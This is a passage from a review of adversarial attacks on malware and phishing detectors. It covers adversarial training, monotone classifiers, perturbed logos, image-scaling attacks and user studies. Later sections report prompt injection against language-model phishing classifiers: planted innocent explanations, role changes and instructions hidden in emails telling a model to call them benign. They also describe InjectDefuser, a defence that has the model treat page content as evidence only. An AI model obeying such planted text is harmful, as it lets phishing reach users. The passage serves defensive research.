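The researchers calculated the effects of each piece of code in advance and used those effects to evaluate the attacks, instead of building every altered app. Some apps in the 2019 experiment failed to build, so some of these altered apps would probably fail too, which makes the attack success rates somewhat optimistic. This matters less for a defence, since the detector has learned to resist at least some apps that nobody could use.

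### What the training costs and where it stops

McFadden and colleagues report that REPLICANT's hardening lowered the average F1 from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month after training. F1 combines the detection rate with precision, the share of flagged apps that are malicious, and a perfect detector scores 100.

F1 does not show how much of this loss comes from false alarms and how much from missed malware. Suppose a detector examines 1,000 apps, of which 100 are malicious, and catches 80 of these with 19 false alarms. Its F1 is 80.4. If it still caught 80 but raised 34 false alarms, its false-alarm rate would rise from 2.1 to 3.8 per cent and its F1 would fall to about 74.8. F1 would fall by about as much if false alarms stayed at 19 and the detector caught only 71 malicious apps. These are very different problems for a defender, and even the first detector would have exceeded the competition's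 1 per cent limit on the false-alarm rate.

The drop in F1 after hardening also varied by detector. Sec-SVM's F1 fell from 78.7 to 60.8. A random forest's fell only from 83.3 to 81.8, even though hardening reduced evasion of the forest to below 4 per cent. Over three years, the hardened detectors did slightly better on average than the originals, apparently because the altered examples prepared some of them for later malware.

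A larger weakness appears when the attacker finds new material. The researchers hardened detectors using half of the catalogue, then gave the attacker progressively more of the other half. REPLICANT evaded the detectors hardened against it 8.7 per cent of the time when the attacker had only the defender's half, and 91.3 per cent of the time when the attacker had the full catalogue.

This is a clear example of an incomplete Δ(x). The detector had learned to resist a wide variety of changes that a real attacker could make, but only changes built from pieces that the developer had collected. Benign apps are public, so an attacker can always collect more.

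Ordinary updates can also weaken hardened detectors. When the researchers updated these detectors each month with 400 newly labelled apps, evasion by an attacker with full access rose from 0.1 to 19.4 per cent. Adding newly disguised malware to each update kept evasion at 0.6 per cent, with almost no loss of F1 compared with ordinary updates. But the attacker in this test kept using what it had learned at the start, and one that also relearned every month would be a harder test.

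By contrast, *Phantomware* (Rullo, 2026) trains a detector on invented vectors instead of generating working files. It creates these vectors in the space of the detector's internal features, starting from benign examples and moving them in directions typical of malware. Rullo argues that working variants take substantial resources to make and check, and that when a new malware family has only a handful of known members, an evasion attack may yield too few variants or too many of the same kind.

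Rullo reports better detection of unseen variants and more resistance to disguised malware. For a new family, the alternative to imperfect vectors may be almost no training examples. The invented vectors can be useful without matching real files, but only tests on real files can show whether they cover the right region of feature space.

### Detectors whose score can only rise

Adversarial training protects against changes that resemble the training examples. A monotone detector is built so that adding a feature can never lower the malware score, whichever feature it is. In symbols, if S is the set of features in an app and o is any set of added features, then:

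f(S together with o) ≥ f(S)

Such a detector avoids the problem of side effects, because any extra features that an addition brings with it can't lower the score either. The guarantee for vectors therefore also applies to real apps, and the developer doesn't need to predict which apps an attacker can build.

The earlier monotone classifiers mentioned in the Android section lost a good deal of accuracy. Herzog and colleagues designed the MalSets detector to reduce this loss. In an ordinary linear detector, enough benign features can cancel out a malicious one. MalSets gives each feature a list of non-negative numbers and keeps only the largest number in each position across these lists. It then multiplies these by non-negative weights and adds up the results.

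In an invented example, a malicious app has two features with the lists (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.4). The largest values in each position are 0.9 and 0.4. With weights of 2 and 1 and a constant of −1.5, the score is 1.8 + 0.4 − 1.5 = 0.7, so the detector classifies the app as malicious. The attacker then adds a benign feature with the list (0.1, 0.3). Neither value exceeds the existing maximum for its position, so the score stays at 0.7, and it would stay there even if the attacker added a hundred more such features.

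The restriction has to cover every step from the features to the score. Herzog and colleagues made only the last layer of an older neural network non-negative, and the full-knowledge attack still evaded it every time because added features could cancel malicious evidence in an earlier layer.

MalSets can also handle features that were unknown during training, because it turns any feature's name into numbers with a general language-processing model. Most Android detectors use a fixed list, often of 10,000 features, and ignore all others. In the test data, 85 per cent of the distinct features had never appeared in the training year.

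The researchers trained detectors on apps from 2021 and tested them from July 2022 to December 2024, with 400 newly labelled apps each month. They ran five attacks that could add at most 100 pieces of benign code to each malicious app. None of the attacks evaded MalSets or any other fully monotone detector. The detectors' design guarantees this result, so the experiment confirms that the guarantee works as intended but is not evidence about other kinds of attack.

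| Type of detector | F1 of ordinary version | F1 of monotone version |
|---|---|---|
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 |
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5 | 23.6 |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 |
| Older neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 |

(F1 without an attack. The scores are low partly because the detectors had to cope with 30 months of change.)

MalSets keeps more of its F1 than the other monotone detectors and scores higher than most of the ordinary ones in the study. But its F1 is still a fifth lower than that of the same design without the monotonic restriction.

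Part of that loss is unavoidable because a monotone detector cannot treat any feature as evidence that an app is benign. If a benign app contains every feature of a malicious one plus some harmless ones, the detector must score the benign app at least as high. It can then catch the malware only by raising a false alarm on the benign app. Herzog and colleagues calculate that this conflict affects 32 per cent of malware with the fixed list of 10,000 features, but only 3 per cent when the detector uses all features.

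Whether the guarantee improves detection overall depends on how much malware is disguised. In another test, the researchers disguised all malware with the 2019 method and added the disguised apps to the monthly updates. MalSets, the monotone version, again scored 38.4, while the ordinary version of the same design scored 36.7 or 30.3, depending on how far the attacker went. MalSets therefore scored 1.7 to 8.1 points higher than the ordinary version when every malicious app was disguised, but 9.7 points lower when none was. By this measure, a defender who rarely meets such attacks would do better with the ordinary version.

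The ordinary version's results under attack came from its updates, which amounted to adversarial training on the attacker's apps. When the updates left out the disguised apps, the same attack evaded this version 96.5 per cent of the time.

The guarantee holds only if every original feature is still present after the attack. An attacker who removes a suspicious feature, or disguises it so that feature extraction no longer finds it, can lower the score. The attack in Track 2 of the competition could disguise the names of an app's components, so it falls partly outside the MalSets guarantee. Herzog and colleagues consider removing malicious features without breaking the malware an open problem. Monotonicity also does not protect against poisoning of the training data.

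## Detectors that read screenshots, logos or page text directly

A monotone detector needs features that are either present or absent, such as a permission in an app, and pixels and sentences do not have that form. Some phishing detectors use no hand-made features. They pass a screenshot, a logo or the text of a page to a neural network trained on examples. This input is very close to what the attacker makes, so it is much easier to turn an evasive input back into a working page.

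### From the score back to the pixels

A colour image is a grid of pixels, each with three values from 0 to 255. Unlike an Android detector's gradient, an image network's gradient shows how to change values that the attacker can set directly in a file.

If the attacker may move every colour value by at most ε, and moves each one in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by roughly

ε × (the sum of the gradient's absolute values over all colour values)

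In an invented example, a logo of 100 by 100 pixels has 30,000 colour values, and changing one of them by one level moves the detector's score by 0.00001 on average. Changing all of them by one level, each in the direction that lowers the score, reduces it by about 0.3, say from 0.95 to 0.65, and a person would see no difference in the logo.

The attacker supplies a web page, not the screenshot. The browser renders the page, and the detector captures the result, often crops it to the logo, and resizes it for the network. The perturbation has to survive all of these steps. If the attacker makes one pixel a level brighter and its neighbour a level darker, and resizing averages the two, the changes cancel out. The attacker can simulate these steps beforehand, but only to the extent that they know them.

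Most image attacks in this field target the logo. A logo-based detector finds the logo in the screenshot and compares it with stored logos of protected brands. If the match is close enough, the detector checks whether the page's domain belongs to that brand, and flags the page if it does not. If no stored logo matches, the detector treats the page as benign, because flagging every unfamiliar logo would cause too many false alarms. The attacker therefore only has to keep the logo from matching any stored one.

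### Perturbed logos

In *Attacking logo-based phishing website detectors with adversarial perturbations*, Lee, Xin and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to produce adversarial logos. They assume the attacker knows that a logo-based detector protects the victims but doesn't know which model it uses. The attacker can infer the detector's decisions, for example by watching whether visitors still reach the phishing page.

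The attacking network, or generator, takes a genuine logo and outputs a perturbation. A second step limits the perturbation's size and adds it to the logo. During training, a logo-recognition model with fixed weights scores the perturbed logo. The generator learns to lower the probability of every protected brand to 0.5 or less, while the detectors needed more than 0.8 to recognise a brand. The attack can still work if the target uses a different recognition model, because perturbations that mislead one model often mislead others.

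The researchers collected 28,263 logo images of 181 brands and attacked three kinds of recognition model. One was a Siamese network, which turns each logo into a list of numbers and measures how similar two lists are, as the well-known 2021 logo-based detector Phishpedia does. The other two used the transformer design now common in image recognition. The attacks achieved evasion rates of up to 95 per cent, and participants in user studies did not notice significant differences between the altered logos and the originals.

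Earlier tests had suggested that such detectors were robust. Phishpedia replaced a smooth part of its network with a step-like one and withstood simple gradient attacks such as FGSM. A step function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient gives an attacker little information about how to change the input. But this protects only against attacks that need that particular gradient, and a generator trained against a different model doesn't need it.

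Lee and colleagues attacked the recognition model but did not study how the logo is extracted from the page, so their 95 per cent result applies only to logos that have already reached the model.

### Small changes and obvious ones

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness and Robustness of Visual Similarity-based Phishing Detection Models*, tested whole detectors, first running seven of them on real phishing pages collected between July 2021 and July 2023. On 312,355 pages imitating brands the detectors were built to recognise, Phishpedia caught 88.0 per cent. Its successor PhishIntention, which also checks whether a page asks for login details, caught 66.2 per cent. On the full set of 451,514 pages, which included other brands, the rates fell to 70.5 and 52.7 per cent. Phishpedia also flagged 16.2 per cent of 2,500 benign snapshots, while PhishIntention flagged none.

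For the robustness test, the researchers altered the logos of 110 well-known brands and pasted them back into screenshots of the brands' pages. Some alterations were plainly visible and based on real phishing pages that had escaped detection. Others were subtle perturbations, including some made with the method of Lee and colleagues. The researchers paired the screenshots with look-alike addresses so that a working detector should flag them.

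| Logo in the screenshot | Phishpedia's detection rate | PhishIntention's detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.7% | 23.9% |
| Removed | 11.4% | 0.8% |
| Recoloured | 17.9% | 12.3% |
| Blurred | 32.2% | 9.2% |
| Different font | 34.7% | 13.2% |
| Resized | 60.6% | 21.2% |
| Subtle perturbations (five methods) | 58.7% | 21.0% |

Recolouring a logo reduced detection far more than any calculated perturbation did. Perturbations from the Lee method lowered Phishpedia's detection rate from 67.7 to 52.7 per cent in one version and to 62.1 per cent in the other, far short of 95 per cent evasion. Part of the gap comes from comparing a best case with an average one. The perturbed logos also came from attacks on other models, and in this test the detector had to find and crop the logo before recognising it. Ji and colleagues did not measure these causes separately.

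The starting rates may be low partly because some look-alike addresses keep the brand's name and change only the ending, so they can pass a domain check that compares only the name. PhishIntention also ignores pages that don't ask for credentials, and some of the 110 pages were brands' main pages.

A gradient attack searches for the smallest change in pixel values that lowers the detector's score. Phishers have no reason to keep pixel changes small as long as visitors still trust the page. Recolouring a logo is a huge change in pixel values but may seem trivial to a visitor. With Sec-SVM, counting changed features similarly overstated the attacker's effort. How much altering a page's appearance reduces visitors' trust is unknown, because Ji and colleagues ran no user study and only checked 500 altered images themselves. A page with no logo presumably loses some victims.

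### Attacks that use the resizing step

Image-recognition networks usually accept only one image size, often 224 by 224 pixels, so the detector has to shrink larger images first. *Adversarial Preprocessing* (Quiring, Klein and colleagues, 2020) analysed attacks in which an image looks like one thing at full size and another after shrinking. Its example is a picture of a cat that becomes a picture of a dog.

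The attacker starts with a source image S and a target image T, and looks for the smallest change Δ that satisfies

scale(S + Δ) ≈ T

This is possible because many scaling methods use only a small fraction of an image's pixels. The simplest, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies single pixels from a regular grid. If it shrinks an image from 2,240 by 2,240 pixels to 224 by 224, it copies one pixel from each block of 100, so an attacker can control the whole small image by changing 1 per cent of the large one. Other methods blend neighbouring pixels, but at this ratio a blend two pixels wide still uses at most four in every 100. If a method uses every pixel, the attacker has to alter so much of the image that people will notice.

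The attacker needs to know the scaling method and the final size, but nothing about the model, its features or its training data. Common software offers only a few scaling methods, so the attacker can find the right one in a few attempts. Making the model more robust does not help, because the shrunken image can be a perfect picture of the target.

In the terms of Apruzzese and colleagues, such an attack on a phishing detector would belong to the website space, although the damage happens during preprocessing, where the scaling code runs as its developers intended. An intruder with write access to the preprocessing space could replace the shrunken image with any other image without changing the page. An outside attacker is more limited, because the full-size image must still convince visitors and the attack stops working if the developer changes the scaling method.

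The scaling attack also reverses Pierazzi and colleagues' constraint that an altered object must come through preprocessing unchanged, because it depends on preprocessing changing the object as much as possible. The 2023 attack on Chrome's image classifier similarly exploited the shrinking of screenshots.

Quiring and colleagues propose cleaning exactly the pixels that the scaling method will use, so the attacker no longer controls the small image. In their tests, this stopped even attackers who adapted to the defence. Konrad Rieck, one of the researchers, said at the time that nobody had yet reported a real attack of this kind (TU Braunschweig, 2020). A follow-up paper, *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023), found that defenders can reliably detect attacks that change the entire shrunken image, even if the attacker adapts. Scaling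 is a short, fixed calculation, so a defender can analyse it completely, which is seldom possible with a neural network.

### A language model that reads page source

An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but text has no equivalent small step from a word like "login" to another word. A gradient can suggest which words matter, but the attacker still has to choose among whole words, so attacks on text usually work by trial and error.

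PhishLang, the detector that runs on the user's machine, uses MobileBERT, a small language model with about 25 million parameters. A parser first extracts the parts of the page that PhishLang's developers considered relevant, such as headings, links, forms and scripts, and discards the styling. The developers therefore still chose the evidence, but left the model to weigh it.

*PhishLang* tested its detector's robustness with 15 changes to page source that another group designed to leave the layout and function intact. Some add hidden elements, and others disguise scripts or the destinations of links. A search program tried the changes on each page and kept those that lowered the detector's confidence most, with a limit of 35 queries to the detector.

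The model caught about 96 per cent of phishing pages in ordinary testing. After the changes, it missed 899 of 6,725, a detection rate of 86.6 per cent. The researchers then repaired the detector and repeated the test, and it missed 91, a rate of 98.6 per cent.

Disguising scripts was the most effective single change, producing wrong answers in 20.9 per cent of cases before the repairs and 1.5 per cent after. These percentages probably refer only to the pages on which that change mattered most, because 20.9 per cent of the full test set would be more pages than the detector missed in total. Pages that already used scripts to react to visitors' behaviour were the hardest to detect. The detector missed 73 of these 198 pages before the repairs and 29 afterwards. Training on 411 more pages of this type raised its detection rate for them to 97.2 per cent.

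Most of the repairs were to the parser, which now skips elements that the browser does not display and checks whether forms and links lead anywhere. Ten of the 15 page changes then had no effect. For several of the others, the researchers retrained the model on altered pages. The parser repairs are in principle more robust than retraining, because they bring what the model receives closer to what a visitor sees. As described, though, they recognise only some of the ways to hide an element. The second test used the same 15 changes as the first, so it does not show how well the repaired detector would handle new ones.

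Some phishing pages evade detection without any disguise. In a separate check on live websites, the original version of the detector missed 261 phishing pages, 118 of which were in languages other than English, mainly Japanese and Spanish. The training data was mostly English.

### Text addressed to the model

General-purpose language models can also classify pages without special training. In the 2024 comparison, GPT-4 classified 94 per cent of pages correctly from the shortened page source, the same share as PhishLang. But these models follow written instructions, which exposes them to the prompt injection that Google was studying for Chrome.

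Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026), in *Clouding the Mirror*, tested this attack on four models from 2025: GPT-5, Grok 4 Fast, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemma 3 27B. They built an imitation login page for each of ten brands, then made 2,000 versions by inserting each of 25 messages in each of eight places, one message per version. Each model received the page source, a screenshot and the address. Without the messages, every model flagged all ten pages in each of five trials.

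Of the five kinds of message, one gave an innocent explanation for the page and one assigned the model a different role. The other three were meant to provoke a refusal, break the format of the answer, or make the model produce so much text that it never finished.

The researchers compared a short prompt that asked only whether the page was phishing, a detailed one with instructions for examining the page, and their own defence, InjectDefuser. They repeated the test with 25 real phishing pages, adding three kinds of message in three places. All the models had also flagged these pages before that.

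| Model | Imitation pages: short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser | Real pages: short prompt | Detailed prompt | InjectDefuser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.1% | 89.9% | 99.7% | 48.0% | 79.1% | 91.1% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 34.9% | 23.8% | 73.9% | 29.8% | 56.4% | 74.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.3% | 24.4% | 38.3% | 22.2% | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.3% | 44.6% | 63.3% | 32.9% | 54.7% | 79.6% |

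(Detection rates with a message on the page, calculated from the reported success rates of the attack. Without a message, the rate was 100 per cent in every case.)

Innocent explanations worked best. With the short prompt, they succeeded on 58.3 per cent of GPT-5's imitation pages and 97.3 per cent of Grok's. Messages in parts of the source that visitors never see generally worked better than messages drawn on the page or inside an image. A model that reads images poorly may miss faint text in a screenshot, so improving its vision can help it recognise a forged page but also expose it to more messages.

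An attacker can also put a message in the page's web address. In 200 tests that changed only the address, the detection rate with the short prompt fell to 80 per cent for GPT-5 and 66.5 per cent for Grok, but stayed at 100 per cent for Gemma.

Koide and colleagues count an attack as successful whenever the model fails to return a valid "phishing" verdict, including when it refuses to answer or gives an unreadable answer. This measure is fair if the rest of the system lets such pages through. If a defender instead blocked them or sent them for a second check, some of these attacks would fail. Attacks that use innocent explanations would still succeed, because they lead the model to give a well-formed but wrong answer.

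InjectDefuser encloses the page's content between markers that the attacker cannot predict and tells the model to treat everything between them as evidence, never as instructions. It can also look up the genuine domains of the brand that the page seems to represent, and it checks the format of the model's answer. The domain list may matter most against a false explanation, since a phisher can write anything on the page but cannot host it on the brand's own domain. In that respect, the domain resembles the conserved features of malicious PDFs.

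The defence helped every model, though some more than others, and its effect on false alarms also varied. On 250 little-known legitimate sites, GPT-5's false-alarm rate was 1.6 per cent with the short prompt and 1.2 per cent with InjectDefuser. Gemma's rose from 6.5 to 25.2 per cent, so much of its improved detection may come from flagging more sites of every kind. GPT-5 took an average of 14.65 seconds to check one site, a long wait for a visitor trying to log in.

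GPT-5's 99.7 per cent also fell to 91.1 per cent on real pages. The test included only 25 real pages, so the exact figure is uncertain, but the imitation pages were probably too easy. All the messages were simple, and nobody wrote any specifically to get past InjectDefuser. Newer models may resist the same messages better, but attackers who can test against the defence will probably write better ones.

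### What remains of the two spaces

The inverse feature-mapping problem almost disappears for a detector that reads page text, because the attacker can write a sentence that would change the verdict directly into the page's source. The problem is mild for detectors that read images, but the page is still rendered, cropped and resized before it reaches the network, and results on logos alone did not fully carry over to whole screenshots.

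A detector that reads page text directly can still be tested in feature space. A language model converts each word into a list of numbers before processing it, and a researcher who owns the model can adjust those numbers along the gradient. The adjusted numbers may fall between those of real words and match no text that could appear on a page. As with other feature-space tests, it is then doubtful whether a phisher could reproduce the attack.

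The distinction between attackers with and without write access to the detector also applies here. An intruder could alter the screenshot after capture, the parser's output or the developer's instructions to the model, but a phisher outside the detector cannot. The phisher's page must still work and convince its visitors, but hidden text has almost no effect on either.

Before language models, an outsider had to break into a detector to change how it judged a page. A web page could supply more or less evidence to Chrome's old filter, but it could not rewrite the filter's weights or move its threshold. A language model receives its instructions and the page in one stream of text. If it mistakes part of the page for instructions, a phisher can influence how it judges the page by changing only the page.

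## What phishers do in practice and what users notice

Most of the attacks described so far took place in laboratories. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence that real attackers use the same methods. They first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for phishing pages that had confused its detector.

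### Pages that confused a commercial detector

In July 2022 alone, one company's deep-learning detector gave roughly 9,000 phishing pages scores close to the boundary between phishing and benign, so experts had to check them by hand. The researchers do not name the company or say that the data came from Norton, though two of them worked at Norton's research group.

The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data. Apruzzese and colleagues attribute most of the failures to natural changes that the developers could not have predicted, so a phisher can confuse a detector without trying to.

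The researchers then looked more closely at a small part of the remainder and released screenshots of 100 pages that seemed evasive. Two researchers tried to infer the tactics from each page's appearance. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, reprint the counts:

| Apparent tactic | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
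| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different visual logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Disguised "Log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several tactics. Fifty-nine of the 147 concern the logo, and anyone with basic image-editing software could make those changes. Apruzzese and colleagues say phishers have known such tricks for decades. In the 2024 comparison of logo detectors, one simple edit of this kind, recolouring the logo, reduced detection far more than any calculated perturbation did.

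The researchers found no sign that real attackers compute gradients, but despite their paper's title, they do not claim to have proved that attackers never do. To be certain how a page was made, they would have to ask the phisher.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients in network intrusions. It cites earlier work by Apruzzese and others and adds no new search.

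*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes an attacker who makes random changes and keeps the ones that work best. This attacker searches for the same weaknesses as a gradient-based attack, but without computing gradients. Real attackers might therefore still find those weaknesses even if they never use gradients.

### Pages the analysts never saw

Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, explain how such pages reach human analysts at a company they call Sigma, which uses a similar detector. They don't say whether Sigma is the company in the other study. Sigma's detector compares a page's appearance with that of well-known brands' pages. It labels the page phishing if it is highly confident that the page imitates a brand, and benign if its confidence is low. Pages in between go into a queue for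 analysts, and users can still open them.

A phishing page that gets a low score therefore never enters the queue. The July 2022 sample also omits such pages because it contains only those about which the detector was uncertain, so it would miss a phisher whose changes worked completely. This matters most for the question of gradients, since an attacker who can calculate the effect of each change can keep making changes until the score is safely benign, as in the high-confidence version of the 2019 Android attack.

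The sample has other limits. A screenshot does not show changes to a page's code, and a blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or just a bad copy. The 100 pages are also a selection from one detector in one month, so the table shows which tactics appeared but not how common they are among phishing pages.

Ji and colleagues, who compared the logo detectors, avoided part of the problem by running them on pages already known to be phishing. The failures therefore included pages that a detector had confidently labelled benign. They examined 6,000 failures by hand and again found fairly simple tactics, such as removing the logo. But somebody had to find and report those pages too, so neither study would include a page that fooled every detector and every visitor.

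### What a phishing page earns

Simple tactics would also make sense financially. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) used data on about 22.6 million visits to 404,628 phishing pages to measure how long phishing attacks lasted and how many people they caught. On average, 21 hours passed between the first and last victim's visit. Anti-phishing organisations detected the attack about nine hours after the first visit, and browser warnings peaked seven hours after that.

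By these averages, the warnings did not reach peak effectiveness until about 16 hours into a 21-hour attack. Better evasion could let phishers reach visitors whom the warnings would have stopped, and might prolong the attack, but it makes no difference for people who visited before any warning appeared.

Oest and colleagues also counted 4.8 million visitors to phishing pages over a year, at least 7.42 per cent of whom supplied their credentials. If they visited the same 404,628 pages, the average page received about 12 visitors and obtained roughly one set of credentials.

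These figures are from before 2020. Google's 2025 estimate of less than ten minutes is not directly comparable, because it covers malicious sites of every kind, whereas Oest and colleagues measured the time between victims' visits. But both sets of figures suggest a phisher has little time to recover money spent on any one page.

The study by Oest and colleagues also supports the argument, raised earlier about Chrome's filter, that evasion requiring a lot of resources is rarely worthwhile for an ordinary phisher. In a conference talk on *SpacePhish*, Apruzzese (2022) cites the study as evidence that most phishing attacks fail, and notes that a person who opens a phishing page may still not enter a password.

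The argument can be written as a condition. A method of evasion pays if

v × g > c / n + m

Here v is the value of one stolen login, g is the number of extra logins the method brings per page, c is the cost of developing the method, n is the number of pages that use it before it stops working, and m is the cost of applying it to one page.

In an invented example, the method costs $5,000 to develop and $1 per page to apply, and it brings one extra login per page, worth $10.

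| Invented phisher | Pages using the method | Cost per page | Extra income per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works alone | 50 | $101 | $10 |
| Sells a phishing kit to others | 5,000 | $2 | $10 |
| Targets one valuable account | 1 | $5,001 | $50,000 |

The phisher working alone would lose money, but the other two rows show why the economic argument doesn't rule out sophisticated attacks. A phishing kit is a ready-made package for building phishing pages. Hasselquist, Kihlberg Gawell and colleagues (2023) note in *Phishing in Style* that with these kits, phishers no longer need to know how to build websites. A kit's author could add an evasion method once and spread its cost over every customer. Oest and colleagues describe an underground economy that already supplies phishers with evasion techniques.

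In a targeted campaign, the attacker does not need many pages, because a single login may be very valuable. In the 2020 study, a small group of campaigns accounted for 89.13 per cent of victims, so the average of about one login per page is too high for most pages and far too low for the most successful campaigns. Those campaigns have the most to gain from good evasion, but a sample of typical phishing pages may contain very few of them.

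Retraining has the opposite effect because it reduces n. If a detector changes after 50 pages, the first row applies even to the author of a popular kit.

### Measuring the cost of an attack

Researchers often measure an attacker's effort by counting queries to the detector. Apruzzese and colleagues tested this measure on a 2021 anti-phishing competition in which teams had to evade a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of the field. A phisher whose page lasts a day might well prefer the faster method.

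Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacks against machine learning from four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted human work. They quote the view that the expensive part of cybercrime is building a tool that produces many varied attacks without an obvious common signature, rather than calculating an adversarial example. If that is right, a shared kit would help attackers far more than a better algorithm would.

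The rest of a defence can also make attacks harder. Facebook's spam detector has four layers, and the first ones are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that need many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The system also combines several layers and delays its response, so a spammer may not learn which message caused it. An experiment that gives the attacker instant access to the last layer's score leaves out most of the work these measures create for an attacker.

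### What people noticed on altered pages

A phishing page also has to convince its visitors. Pierazzi and colleagues call this constraint plausibility, and Yuan and colleagues measured it for whole phishing pages. In July and August 2023, Yuan's team recruited 470 people in the United States. Each participant rated 15 screenshots, each showing a page for a different well-known brand, on a scale from "definitely phishing" to "definitely legitimate".

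Every participant saw seven legitimate pages. Half also saw eight ordinary phishing pages, while the other half saw four phishing pages altered in the laboratory and four of the real evasive pages from July 2022. The laboratory pages had all evaded a random forest that caught 98 per cent of unaltered phishing pages, with a false-alarm rate of 4 per cent.

| Phishing page | Participants who recognised it as phishing | Explanations that mentioned the change |
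|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% | – |
| Typos added to the text | 85% | 69 of 93 |
| Small images added at the bottom | 50–56% | 8 of 61 |
| Password visible while typing | 50–56% | 11 of 137 |
| Background image added | 50–56% | 3 of 89 |
| Real evasive pages | 63% | Unknown |

(The study reports the three middle rates as a range. The last column counts only the explanations that the researchers could classify.)

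Typos were the only change that led people to recognise a laboratory page as phishing. The number of pixels changed is a poor guide to what visitors will notice. Replacing the entire background changes far more of the screen than misspelling a word, but people noticed it much less. When participants explained why they thought a page was phishing, 38 per cent of the explanations mentioned the text and only 9 per cent mentioned images.

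People also recognised the real evasive pages as phishing more often than ordinary phishing pages, a statistically significant difference. Blurry logos and similar tricks may make a page less convincing, but the real pages may also have been worse copies to begin with, and they imitated only eight of the 15 brands. The laboratory comparison better isolates the effect of a trick because the researchers chose the change themselves.

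Participants knew the study was about phishing, so Yuan and colleagues treat the results as an upper limit on how well people recognise such pages. That seems right in that participants were probably more suspicious than usual, but the screenshots left out the web address and people could not interact with the page. Some might have done better with the address in view, although earlier studies suggest that most people make little use of it.

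To avoid putting people on their guard, Draganovic and colleagues advertised their survey as a study of website content. They asked 126 volunteers, mostly from German-speaking countries, whether each of 20 screenshots showed a page of a popular brand. Eighteen of the screenshots were phishing pages from Sigma. On a scale from 1 (disagree) to 5 (agree), the average answer for these was about 4, and for the first five it was around 4.5.

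Participants rated later pages lower, and those with an interest in IT became more sceptical than others. But the researchers had put the most convincing pages first, so the lower ratings could reflect growing suspicion, less convincing pages or both. The question was also indirect, since someone might agree that a screenshot shows a Netflix page and still hesitate to type a password into it.

People in the American study were slightly more likely to misjudge pages from brands they visited often, and people in the European study were easier to deceive if they knew the brand. Yuan and colleagues suspect that overconfidence is the reason.

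### Passing the detector and losing the visitor

A phisher earns nothing when a page gets past the detector and the visitor then closes it. The visitor may even report the page, which puts it on a blocklist sooner. For an attack to succeed, both the detector and the visitor have to be wrong:

share of visits that deceive someone = (1 − d) × u

where d is the chance that the detector blocks the page and u is the share of people who would take it for genuine. The results from the American study give a rough idea of u. The next table assumes that altered pages always evade the detector. The weak detector blocks 14 per cent of unaltered pages, the rate measured for Chrome's filter between 2019 and 2023, and the strong one blocks 98 per cent, like the random forest.

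| Page | Share deceived if they see it (u) | Share deceived overall, weak detector | Share deceived overall, strong detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 49% | 42% | 1% |
| Typos | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Other laboratory changes | 44–50% | 44–50% | 44–50% |

Against the weak detector, the phisher would lose almost two-thirds of the victims by adding typos, yet each of these pages would still count as a success in an experiment that tested only the detector. Against the strong detector, a page with typos does much better than an unaltered one because people get to see it. By this calculation, typos are worth adding only if the detector would otherwise block more than about 69 per cent of the pages.

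But a phisher would have little reason to choose typos in either case, since the other changes also evade the detector and hardly anybody notices them. Yuan and colleagues similarly conclude that defenders should first deal with pages that fool both the detector and its users.

### Cloaking and invisible characters

The field samples from 2022 are too old to show how phishers use language models to write pages. These models could make text-based evasion more attractive because they can reword a page without adding the spelling mistakes that people notice.

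More recent reports describe attackers who keep the malicious page away from the detector. In cloaking, a site shows harmless content to automated scanners and the phishing page to real visitors. According to Help Net Security's *PhishLumos* (2026), modern phishing campaigns increasingly use cloaking or block automated retrieval. Cloaking does not require any change to the page that people see, so it need not make that page less convincing. The phisher has to recognise a scanner but does not need to know which features the detector uses. In 2020, Oest and colleagues found that cloaking delayed browser warnings.

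A sample like the one from July 2022 would probably miss a phishing page if cloaking had shown the company's scanner a harmless page instead. Phishers may therefore use cloaking far more often than the counts of blurry logos suggest.

Microsoft (2026) found phishing messages about financial matters that used another simple method to evade filters. They contained characters that a computer stores but does not display. The researchers had been searching email for instructions to AI systems hidden in these characters, and the number of matches rose sharply on 9 February 2026. The phishers were presumably using the characters to break up words that a filter would look for, which would work without any AI system reading the message.

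### Hidden text aimed at AI filters

Some phishers include text aimed at the filter. *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection* (Apostol, August 2025) reported on phishing emails that warned Gmail users about expiring passwords and also contained what might be instructions to an AI system. A clearer case followed on 6 September, when a fake Booking.com invoice, described in SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners*, contained a large block of hidden text. Part of it was an instruction for a language model to classify the email as benign. Other parts were irrelevant comments in several languages, probably meant to confuse scanners that identify a message's language.

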